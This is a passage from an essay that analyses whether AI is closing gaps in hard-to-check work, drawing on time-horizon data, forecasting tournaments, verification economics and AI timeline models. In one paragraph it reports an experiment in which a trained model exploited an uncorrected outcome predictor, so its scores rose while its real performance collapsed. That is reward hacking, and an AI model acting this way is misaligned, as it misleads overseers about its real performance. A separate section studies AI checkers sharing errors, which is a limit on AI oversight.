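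The lag is also uncertain because the horizons are uncertain. In a note from January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, a lag calculated from this one model could differ by 14 months depending on which end of the range is right.

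The doubling time is uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from the same month, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the tasks were different. For a 50-fold gap, that would shorten the estimated lag from about 20 months to 16 or 17. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

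AI has since passed the range that METR's current tasks can measure reliably, which ends at 16 hours according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The formula needs the horizons of both fields, so METR's figures can no longer show exactly how far other work trails software. The difference between fields can still be very large. METR's January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

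METR's software tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and scored automatically. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when a grader judges the work as a whole. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks chosen for what they revealed about AI research. One used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, which have no answer key. Such tests could eventually provide the missing trend for hard-to-check reasoning, if METR keeps the material and grading the same across models.

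### A large gap within software

Some software tasks are quick and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's programming tests. He had expected it to be only four times as long, and he thought the true figure might be well over 100 times.

With a doubling time of four months, the lag formula converts a ratio of 20, or 4.3 doublings, into a lead of about 17 months. Greenblatt had expected a lead of eight months, which corresponds to a ratio of 4, or two doublings. If, as he believes, horizons on the easily checked tasks are growing faster and faster, the calculation understates how hard it is to catch up.

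Greenblatt attributes most of this gap to differences in how easily an agent can check its own work and improve it in small steps. He also thinks the tasks AI still fails in METR's collection tend to be less typical of software engineering. Scarce data can't easily explain the gap, since all the tasks involve software. Automatic grading doesn't explain it either, because METR's tasks also have it.

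Greenblatt estimated that horizons on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. Combining his figures makes horizons on easily checked software 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work at an AI company, which is about as large as the gap METR found in 2025 between software and computer use. However, the gap between METR's tests and companies' internal work didn't seem to be growing quickly.

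These are one researcher's estimates from before the latest models. They are also for a 50% success rate, and Greenblatt thought horizons at 90% were much shorter. The figures still show that a single number for "programming" can be misleading, because AI could complete months of work on one software project and fail at a day's work on another.

### Progress that pass-or-fail scores hide

When 12 models tried to reproduce an AI safety study with 14 requirements, pass-or-fail scores hid years of progress. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, while o3's programs looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned two opponents in a game into partners. Pass-or-fail scoring counts both kinds of program as failures.

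Some arithmetic shows why success then seems to arrive suddenly. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, and the results are independent:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 50% to 80% is twice as large an improvement as raising it from 80% to 95%, but it barely affects the final score. Claude Fable 5 could therefore be handling most of each task well despite scoring 3% on AA-Briefcase. Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several at once, so the score usually rises less abruptly.

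The RLI followed this pattern. At launch, automation rates were all close to zero, but newer models consistently beat older ones when their deliverables were compared in pairs. The automation rate rose sharply within the following year. The same effect can make later progress look faster than it is. The jump from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months may partly reflect many projects that were already close to acceptable.

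Researchers still have to show that a flat score hides progress, because the score is equally consistent with a model that isn't improving. To tell the difference, they need a record of partial success or direct comparisons between older and newer models' work, and such records are rare for long-term strategy or research judgement.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the best-documented case of AI nearly catching up with experts at a skill where feedback is slow. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which automated forecasters (bots) and a team of ten professionals assign probabilities to the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known, usually within a few months.

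For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the professionals' combined forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference per question for six seasons:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
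| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. Individual professionals are still ahead of individual bots, but by less than before, taking six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from a separate test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

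A few noisy measurements can't establish whether a gap is growing. By mid-2025, the measured gap had more than doubled in two seasons, from 8.9 points to 20.03, but *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) notes that the uncertainty was large enough for the true gap to have stayed at around 15 points the whole time. The same limitation applies to the newer tests of office work and business management.

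Better models are probably only part of the explanation. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give each model recent news and nearly the same prompt every season. In earlier tournaments, at least one of these bots always finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 none did. The winning bot searched several sources in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Much of the remaining advantage therefore came from the tools and procedures people built around the models.

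Forecasting also has advantages that much hard-to-check work lacks. Every question has a clear answer by a known date, and bot makers can study the results of past questions. The tournaments don't test predictions about the next decade or decisions about how to act on a forecast. Even so, the tournament results count against the idea that AI needs feedback within seconds to match experts.

### Which gaps are closing?

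The evidence gives different answers depending on whether the comparison is with people or with AI's performance in software:

| Kind of work | Gap with people | Gap with software |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting over a few months | Nearly gone | No common measure |
| Freelance projects | Shrinking fast | Possibly shrinking, by a rough conversion |
| Self-contained office tasks | Gone according to AI graders | No common measure |
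| Operating a computer | Shrinking in 2025 | Roughly steady in 2025, at about two years |
| Self-driving | Shrinking slowly in 2025 | Widening in 2025 |
| Judgement in research | Shrinking slowly, in Greenblatt's experience | Widening, in Greenblatt's experience |
| Running a business | Large, with some improvement | No common measure |

AI has improved fastest where a person could describe the task fully and experts or events could settle how well AI had done it. It has improved most slowly in self-driving and research judgement, which have little else in common. AI is not falling further behind human performance on anything in the table, but most of the work that is hardest to check has not been measured for long enough to show a trend.

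Customs law in a small country isn't in the table because none of these tests covers it. A useful measurement wouldn't have to be expensive. A customs authority could set aside 50 unpublished disputes that the courts have already decided, have each new model write an opinion without seeing the outcome, and ask three lawyers to compare it with one written by a colleague. With 50 cases, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank similar models but good enough to detect a rise like the one on the Remote Labor Index. The authority would have to keep the cases private and use the same standard every year.

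## Which limits could last?

A lasting limit is one that better models wouldn't remove, and in customs law it could take several forms. AI might never become as good as the best lawyers, the only one of these outcomes that would contradict the long-term claim. AI and the lawyers might both reach a point where nobody can predict how the courts will rule. Or AI might write excellent opinions that importers can't safely use because checking them costs too much.

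### Slow feedback

Wei's diet of bison and broccoli would take years to test, no matter how intelligent its inventor was. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes an essay in which Amodei discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence". He uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. Extra intelligence might likewise achieve little in medicine or public policy while people wait for results.

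In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader of the essay doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable. Better reasoning can reduce the number of waits. Suppose there are 16 possible reasons why a school policy is failing, and each trial takes two years. Ruling out the reasons one at a time could take 15 trials, or 30 years. If each trial rules out half of the remaining reasons, four trials are enough, which takes eight years. Running trials side by side could cut that to two years, but better planning can't shorten a two-year trial.

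Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait for a final result by finding early signs that predict it, as cancer researchers do when they use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early signs. The method uses old data to learn how early results relate to later ones, then predicts a new programme's later results from its early ones. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate an effect that would otherwise have taken nine years to observe. The standard errors were also 35% smaller.

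The method goes wrong if a programme has effects that don't show up in the early signs. A diet might lower blood pressure within six months, which usually predicts fewer heart attacks, while slowly damaging the kidneys. The old data must also come from a similar setting. A World Bank blog post gives the example of using Mexican social security records to interpret a job-training trial in Guatemala. Researchers can test the method on trials that have already finished, as Bernard, Lee and Wang do in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* with nine trials from development economics.

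Simulations have a similar weakness. They can replace waiting for real results when people know the rules of the system, but a simulation of a diet can be only as accurate as our knowledge of how food affects the body over decades.

Developers could also train AI on estimates of outcomes before the real ones arrive. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proposes that one model predict outcomes and score another model's claims against those predictions. Real outcomes would then correct the predictor as they arrive. In a small programming experiment with an uncorrected predictor, the trained model's scores rose while its real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the predictor with a limited stream of real results, the trained model ended up performing six times as well. But a program's real result is available within seconds, whereas a model training on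 customs disputes could spend two years learning to exploit the predictor's mistakes before the first court ruling corrected them.

People have to wait for results too, so slow feedback alone gives them no permanent advantage over AI. AI has already nearly caught up with professional forecasters on questions that take months to resolve.

### No agreed standard of success

If critics can't agree on what makes a novel good, nobody can prove that AI writes better or worse novels than people. People have always written novels, argued about philosophy and chosen business strategies without an agreed standard, so the lack of one doesn't show that AI is behind.

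Readers could still detect a large gap between human and AI stories by comparing pairs without knowing who wrote them. Some pairs would be by two people and others by a person and an AI. If readers chose the human story in 80% of the mixed pairs, AI would be behind, even though the readers couldn't say exactly what they were looking for. If they chose it half the time, and disagreed about as much as they did over two human stories, any remaining lag would be small.

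Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, thinks people overestimate how much vague standards protect them. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he calls appeals to taste and judgement "mostly cope", because AI keeps making more kinds of work measurable. He makes exceptions for frontier research, for politics and other work that depends on social consensus, and for deciding what is worth caring about.

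Of these exceptions, frontier research often gets an answer eventually, so its main difficulty is slow feedback. Political questions may never get one. Catalini describes politics as a power struggle with no optimal solution for a machine to compute. If half a town wants a school and the other half wants a road, even a perfect reasoner can't discover which one the town prefers. Residents might take an AI's advice on costs and still insist on voting, because they have a right to decide.

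A preference for work made by people could limit AI indefinitely, but this limit has nothing to do with reasoning ability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that buyers will pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because a person's time went into them. Better AI would not satisfy a buyer who wants something made by a person.

### Missing evidence

Suppose the meaning of a tariff heading depends on what negotiators agreed at a meeting in 1975, and nobody took notes. If the surviving documents fit two readings equally well, even a perfect reasoner will choose the right one only half the time.

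Someone might still find new evidence, for example by interviewing a retired negotiator or searching another country's archive. A strong reasoner might also notice clues in the existing documents that people had missed. A negotiator who remembers a meeting has information that no model has, but only until she dies or writes down what she remembers.

People can replace missing records with new ones if the same kinds of events still happen, and experts create some of these records whenever they correct AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", because experts are paid to check AI while producing the data that trains their replacement. Privacy could be a longer-lasting obstacle. A patient may tell a doctor things that she would never let a machine record, and that might not change however capable the machine became.

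### When checking is harder than producing

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Many people assume otherwise, and the post traces this intuition to a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. Checking a solution to these problems is probably much easier than finding one, but the class contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

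The post offers a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually finishes, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle every program, while the writer needs only one that halts.

Ordinary software poses a similar problem because it has to work for every possible input. Lecture notes from Harvard (2021) analyse binary search, a standard method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. With more than two billion items, the sum can exceed the largest number that 32 bits can hold and start again from zero. For example, the program would calculate the midpoint between 2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,650 as 1. Ordinary tests would rarely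 use a list that long.

The best reply in the forum debate is that whoever requests the work can insist on a form that is easy to check. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can reject one that is barely over and ask for a taller one. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, supports part of this reply. It shows that finding correct statements about a program is harder, in a precise mathematical sense, than checking statements that someone supplies.

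Specific criticisms are often easy to check too. A programmer might never find the error in binary search, but anyone who knows the two positions can confirm it in seconds. Others object that confirming one error is very different from confirming that there are none. An author trying to deceive the checker would also look for cases the checker is likely to miss.

Asking for checkable work makes particular sense when AI produces it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct the reasoning. An AI could do more of that work in advance with little effort. In a customs opinion, for example, it could quote the exact passage that supports each claim, so a lawyer could check the quotations in minutes.

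Some claims would remain difficult to check. The lawyer would need a complete archive and a reliable search to confirm that no ruling contradicts the opinion, and no format would let her confirm that the tribunal will agree. Strict requirements can also exclude good work, since an expert may have a sound hunch without an argument that anyone can check. Reddy and Karmakar call this loss the "legibility tax".

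### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues turn the difficulty of checking into an economic model. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce but not cheap to check, so the capacity to check will limit how much AI work people can safely use. The simplest version of the model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of automating the task, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. In the second formula, w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the real result is known, and S is the expert's experience. Automation is worthwhile if it costs less than the wage w, and checking is affordable if it costs less than a budget B. This gives four zones:

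| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If, in arbitrary units, the wage is 100, the budget is 500 and the expert's experience is 10, people can afford to check any task whose result arrives within 50 days. The wristband dispute takes at least two years, so checking an opinion on it would cost about 7,300, nearly 15 times the budget. More computing power (K) eventually makes every task cheap to automate, but it doesn't lower the cost of checking, because K isn't in that formula. The share of work that AI can safely do therefore can't exceed the share that people can afford to check.

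That share could even shrink if AI does the work that junior employees used to learn from, because fewer people would become experienced enough to check AI's work. Halving S in the example would cut the limit from 50 days to 25. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The core version treats wages and budgets as given, although stricter liability laws could lead companies to spend more on checking. It also counts unchecked AI work as adding nothing to useful output, even when the work is correct. In practice, people rely on plenty of unchecked work from colleagues.

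Catalini and colleagues' treatment of waiting time is also debatable. A senior lawyer can review an opinion in an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues count the wait for the court's decision as a cost because the reviewer remains responsible until the result is known. Their formula has no term for how often the AI is wrong, though a reviewer should charge much less to take responsibility for an AI that is wrong once in 10,000 cases than for one that is wrong once in ten.

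Sampling can also reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose a lawyer checks 300 opinions chosen at random from 10,000 and finds no errors. If 1% or more of the opinions were wrong, she would find no errors in such a sample less than 5% of the time. The same 300 checks would be enough for a million opinions. Catalini and colleagues expect people to rely on sampling, but their model treats work outside the sample as unverified. That is reasonable if one rare error could be disastrous, but too strict if customers mainly care about average quality.

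### Could AI do the checking?

Catalini and colleagues include AI checkers in an extension of their model. These would get cheaper as computing power grew, which seems to remove the cap, but the model adds a large penalty because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may make the same mistakes. The size of that penalty is assumed, not measured. Their definitions also favour their conclusion, because once a machine can measure whether work passes a check, they reclassify that check as ordinary production. This makes human checking a bottleneck by definition, and the important question is how much of it will remain.

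Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. The rate at which both checkers accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both would accept 2.1%. Adding the weaker checker would still catch more than half of the false claims that the better one accepts, but far fewer than if their errors were independent.

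Using models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly. In the worked example, reducing the correlation by 0.1 would lower the rate from 2.1% to 1.5%, whereas halving both checkers' error rates would lower it to 1.0%.

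More accurate checkers may also share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people, so asking all three was only slightly more informative than asking one.

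*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the models were catching some of their own errors.

Checkers may also have to keep improving as a field matures. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows mathematically that a fixed error rate can become unacceptable as easy discoveries run out. For example, five false results do little harm among 200 real discoveries, but if there are only two real discoveries, most of the results are false.

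AI checkers are therefore likely to raise the cap but not remove it. They will probably help most when they have evidence the first model lacked, such as the full text of every ruling a customs opinion cites.

### What each limit would limit

The candidates can be sorted by whether they hold back AI compared with people, any reasoner at all, or the use of AI:

| Possible limit | Mainly limits | Could it keep AI below people? |
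|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback | Any reasoner | Not by itself |
| No agreed standard | Any reasoner | Only where people want the work to come from a person |
| Lost evidence | Any reasoner | Only while people remember what no record contains |
| Evidence that people keep private | AI compared with people | Yes, for as long as people trust each other with it and not AI |
| Having to check every possible case | Any reasoner | No |
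| Cost of checking | Use | No, though it could keep people in charge of work that AI does better |
| Needing many more examples than people do | AI compared with people | Yes, if models never learn more efficiently |

Limits that apply to every reasoner, such as slow feedback, could still hurt AI more than people. Slow feedback keeps examples scarce, and models need more examples than people do to learn. This is probably the strongest argument that AI reasoning will keep falling short, but it holds only if models never learn to make up for the scarcity by reading and reasoning.

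The cost of checking could last even if AI became better than every customs lawyer. An importer might still pay a lawyer to sign each opinion, because the lawyer has insurance and the importer can sue her. Someone who judged AI's progress by the number of lawyers employed would then underestimate the quality of its advice.

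## How do forecasters reason from gaps to dates?

Forecasters who think all of these limits will eventually disappear still have to estimate how long that will take. Some base their date on the necessary skill they expect AI to acquire last. Others extend a benchmark trend and add time for whatever the benchmark leaves out, or expect AI systems that write code to speed up the research that closes the remaining gaps. Some argue that the length of the tasks AI can handle will grow at an accelerating rate, and others that progress depends on one missing ability, learning on the job. Forecasters often combine several of these approaches.

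### Waiting for the slowest skill

Suppose advising importers takes three skills: finding the relevant rulings, constructing an argument and predicting how a tribunal will react. AI can do the whole job only once it has all three, so forecasting when it can do the job means forecasting when it will acquire the last of them.

If each skill has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, the chance of having all three depends on how closely their progress is linked:

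| Link between the skills | Chance that all three have arrived |
|---|---|
| None (independent) | 12.5% |
| Partial (a correlation of 0.5, assuming bell-curve arrival times) | 25% |
| One general ability drives all three | 50% |

Believing in general ability largely means believing that these skills are correlated. Two forecasters can agree about each skill and still differ by a factor of four on the probability that AI can do the job, because one expects the skills to arrive independently and the other expects them to arrive together. The difference grows with the number of skills. If a job needs ten skills and each has a 50% chance of arriving, the chance of having all ten is 0.1% if they are independent, but still 50% if a single ability drives them all.

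One skill can still lag behind the others even when they are highly correlated. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being able to find rulings, a 90% chance of being able to construct arguments and a 20% chance of being able to predict tribunals. The chance that it has all three skills is 16% if they are independent and at most 20% if they are linked. When one skill is clearly behind, the forecast depends almost entirely on that skill.

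The main objection is that AI could transform a field without mastering every skill in it. Greenblatt therefore also forecasts "parity", the point at which a field would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its people. People might still be better at parts of the work then. Wiblin similarly suggests that AI might succeed at AI research despite being only adequate at some of it, because so many copies would be working so fast. A forecast based on when AI masters the last skill may correctly date the end of human involvement but place AI's main effects much too late.

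### A benchmark plus the gaps it leaves

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, explain how they forecast one of its main milestones, a "superhuman coder" that can do any programming task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their preferred method has five steps:

1. Extend the trend on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, until AI matches roughly the best human result after eight hours' work.
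2. List what such an AI would still be unable to do in a real company.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.
4. Add up the months.
5. Convert the total to calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up research and for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Lifland, Jurkovic and two forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave these median estimates, in months:

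| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

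The third row is an estimate of how much longer AI takes to become capable of programming tasks when the results are hard to check. Jurkovic based his figure partly on METR's software tasks, which METR had rated for messiness. On messy tasks that take people less than an hour, the best AI of early 2025 did about as well as AI had done on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that AI agents used RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so losing it might hurt the agents' performance more.

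These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the third row runs from 0.8 to 45 months. He reached it by multiplying three rough guesses, including how much of the gap earlier progress would have closed.

The estimated total also depends on how correlated the gaps are. Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, but that is the median of the total only if the gaps all turn out long or short together. If they are independent, the median total is longer, because at least one gap will probably take far longer than expected. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a positive correlation, reasoning that whatever makes one capability hard to achieve probably affects the others.

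The method's key assumption is that forecasters can list the gaps in advance. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI closes the first ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would not be enough for superhuman programming, but concedes that people once thought AI would need general intelligence to master chess. The last row of the table allows for surprises, but the size of that allowance is a guess. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* adds that working inside any such model makes it hard to consider every factor.

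The starting trend may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asks why people still write their own emails when most take less than an hour and AI could already do hour-long software tasks half the time. One reason is that AI lacks context, such as what the sender discussed at lunch or wants from the exchange. Another is reliability. By Ho's rough extrapolation, an AI that succeeds at hour-long tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks that take less than a minute.

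### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages and no list of gaps. The first stage extends METR's time horizons until AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The second estimates how long AI's research judgement will then take to match that of the best human researcher. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

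The new model also predicts a much smaller research speed-up from partial automation. The old model left out the computing power that experiments need. It also assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, it would permanently double the speed of progress, even though improvements get harder to find. A programming error in the old model also exaggerated the effect of partial automation. In one example, the model calculated a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

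These corrections, along with slower assumed growth in computing power and staff and other smaller changes, moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later when both models used their median settings. The AI Futures Project says the improvements to its model changed its views more than the new evidence about AI did. A date from such a model can therefore depend mostly on how its makers chose to represent research, even when it is precise to the month.

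In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to full automation = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift when AI can replace the programmers, and T is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that u was 2, U was 20 and T was five months, which gives about 21 months. Raising U to 32 would give 25 months. Keeping U at 20 but lowering u to 1.2 would give 33 months. That value of u is the upper figure from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated uplift. The result therefore depends more on the estimate of today's uplift than on the choice of final threshold, but much of the evidence about today's uplift comes from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

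A third version extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three versions gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, though it admits that its existing views may have influenced its choice of settings. But all three forecast when programming will be automated, so their agreement does little to show when work that is harder to check will be.

### Programming first, then everything else

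Some forecasters expect AI to close the gap in programming first and then use that ability to close the gaps in other fields. AI programmers would let companies test ideas faster and find whatever the weaker fields need, such as a way to learn from fewer examples. A niche field could therefore lag for years and then catch up quickly, even if no developer had worked on it directly.

Commenting on an essay by Second Thoughts, Lifland says everyone agrees that AI research needs more than programming. People who expect rapid progress think either that AI programmers would help develop the missing skills faster, or that programming skill will carry over well enough to the rest of research. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives an example of the first view. If an ability were 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, automated programming might shorten the last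 5 to 15 of those years to between one and three. That would require research to go about five times as fast.

Automating programming alone probably can't produce such a large speed-up. If AI made programming instant, research would go twice as fast if programming had taken half of all research time, but only 1.4 times as fast if it had taken 30%. Wiblin doubts that instant, unlimited code would necessarily double the speed of research at Anthropic.

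Computing power is probably the tightest constraint, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments and more staff would have to share the same ones. Wiblin mentions a researcher who says that some of his doctoral work, which took a year, would now take an afternoon. Better tools have made such work hundreds of times faster, but overall progress stayed roughly constant over that decade because the remaining problems got harder. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, another reason for delay is that even millions of automated researchers may be unable to do all their work in parallel.

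Better judgement would help, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. But Greenblatt thought in early 2026 that AI was several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human researchers. He also thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly uninspired research, so very fast AI with moderately good judgement could still help substantially.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, better judgement alone may not be enough to keep research accelerating. In the median case, if only judgement improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last, though doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Later evidence was more favourable to rapid progress. In August, one of the forecasters cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgement, but only on tasks with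 checkable answers.

In November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic that supports the first part of the argument. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, which would mean AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this acceleration very unexpected and moved their forecasts much earlier.

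METR's estimate is uncertain, and other assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR also removed from the public report the evidence that faster growth in training compute can't explain the change. More importantly for hard-to-check fields, most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results. The study is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but it can't show that the faster research is closing gaps in those fields.

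### Longer tasks at an accelerating rate

If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, forecasters can easily calculate when AI will be able to complete very long projects. Greenblatt thinks this calculation will eventually be too pessimistic, because an AI that could repair all its own mistakes could complete projects of any length. As AI approaches that point, each doubling of its time horizon should be easier than the one before.

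Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and any mistake it misses ruins the project:

| Mistakes the agent catches | Project length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 95% | 1,386 steps |
| 97.5% | 2,772 steps |
| 100% | No limit |

The first doubling requires an improvement of 5 percentage points, and the second only 2.5. If the agent improved by one point a month, the doublings would take five months, then two and a half, and the limit would disappear after ten months. But if the share of mistakes it missed halved every five months, each doubling would take five months. The argument therefore depends on whether the last few mistakes are much harder to catch than the earlier ones.

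Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for acceleration in a simpler forecast that extended time horizons directly. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from the 15-minute horizon (at 80% success) and 4.5-month doubling time they used, the wait for a given horizon would be:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
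| One month of work | 42 months | 28 months |
| One year of work | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Nobody knows which row to use. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Acceleration makes this disagreement less important, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whichever row is used. But the result then depends heavily on the rate of acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing this rate alone in the AI Futures Model could move the date for automated programming by 21 years. METR suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the rate accurately.

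The faster growth in horizons since 2024 doesn't settle the matter. Kokotajlo argued in December 2025 that it probably came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't sustain once reinforcement learning used most of their training compute. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, although the argument about recovering from mistakes gives little reason to expect that.

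Greenblatt's evidence for acceleration comes from easily checked software, where agents can run tests, while an AI customs adviser has no such test. Even if Greenblatt is right about where all fields are heading, acceleration would first increase programming's lead over work that is hard to check.

### Learning on the job

Patel notes that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't have to practice with every program they might someday need. He reasons that building in such skills beforehand would be pointless if models were about to learn them on the job. He concludes that models still lack this essential ability, often called continual learning, and that AI able to do nearly all office work isn't imminent.

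This makes him cautious about the short term, because most jobs involve skills specific to one workplace that change from day to day. It also makes him very optimistic about the long term. An AI that learned on the job could share its experience with every other copy. One copy might work in a customs office and another in a hospital laboratory, and a central model could combine what they learned. This would especially help niche fields, because developers wouldn't have to build training tasks for them.

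Patel expects the ability to improve gradually, as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt did after GPT-3. He finds it implausible that automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn could solve the problem. He also argues that if companies expected to automate AI research soon, they wouldn't need to teach models to make a consultant's slides.

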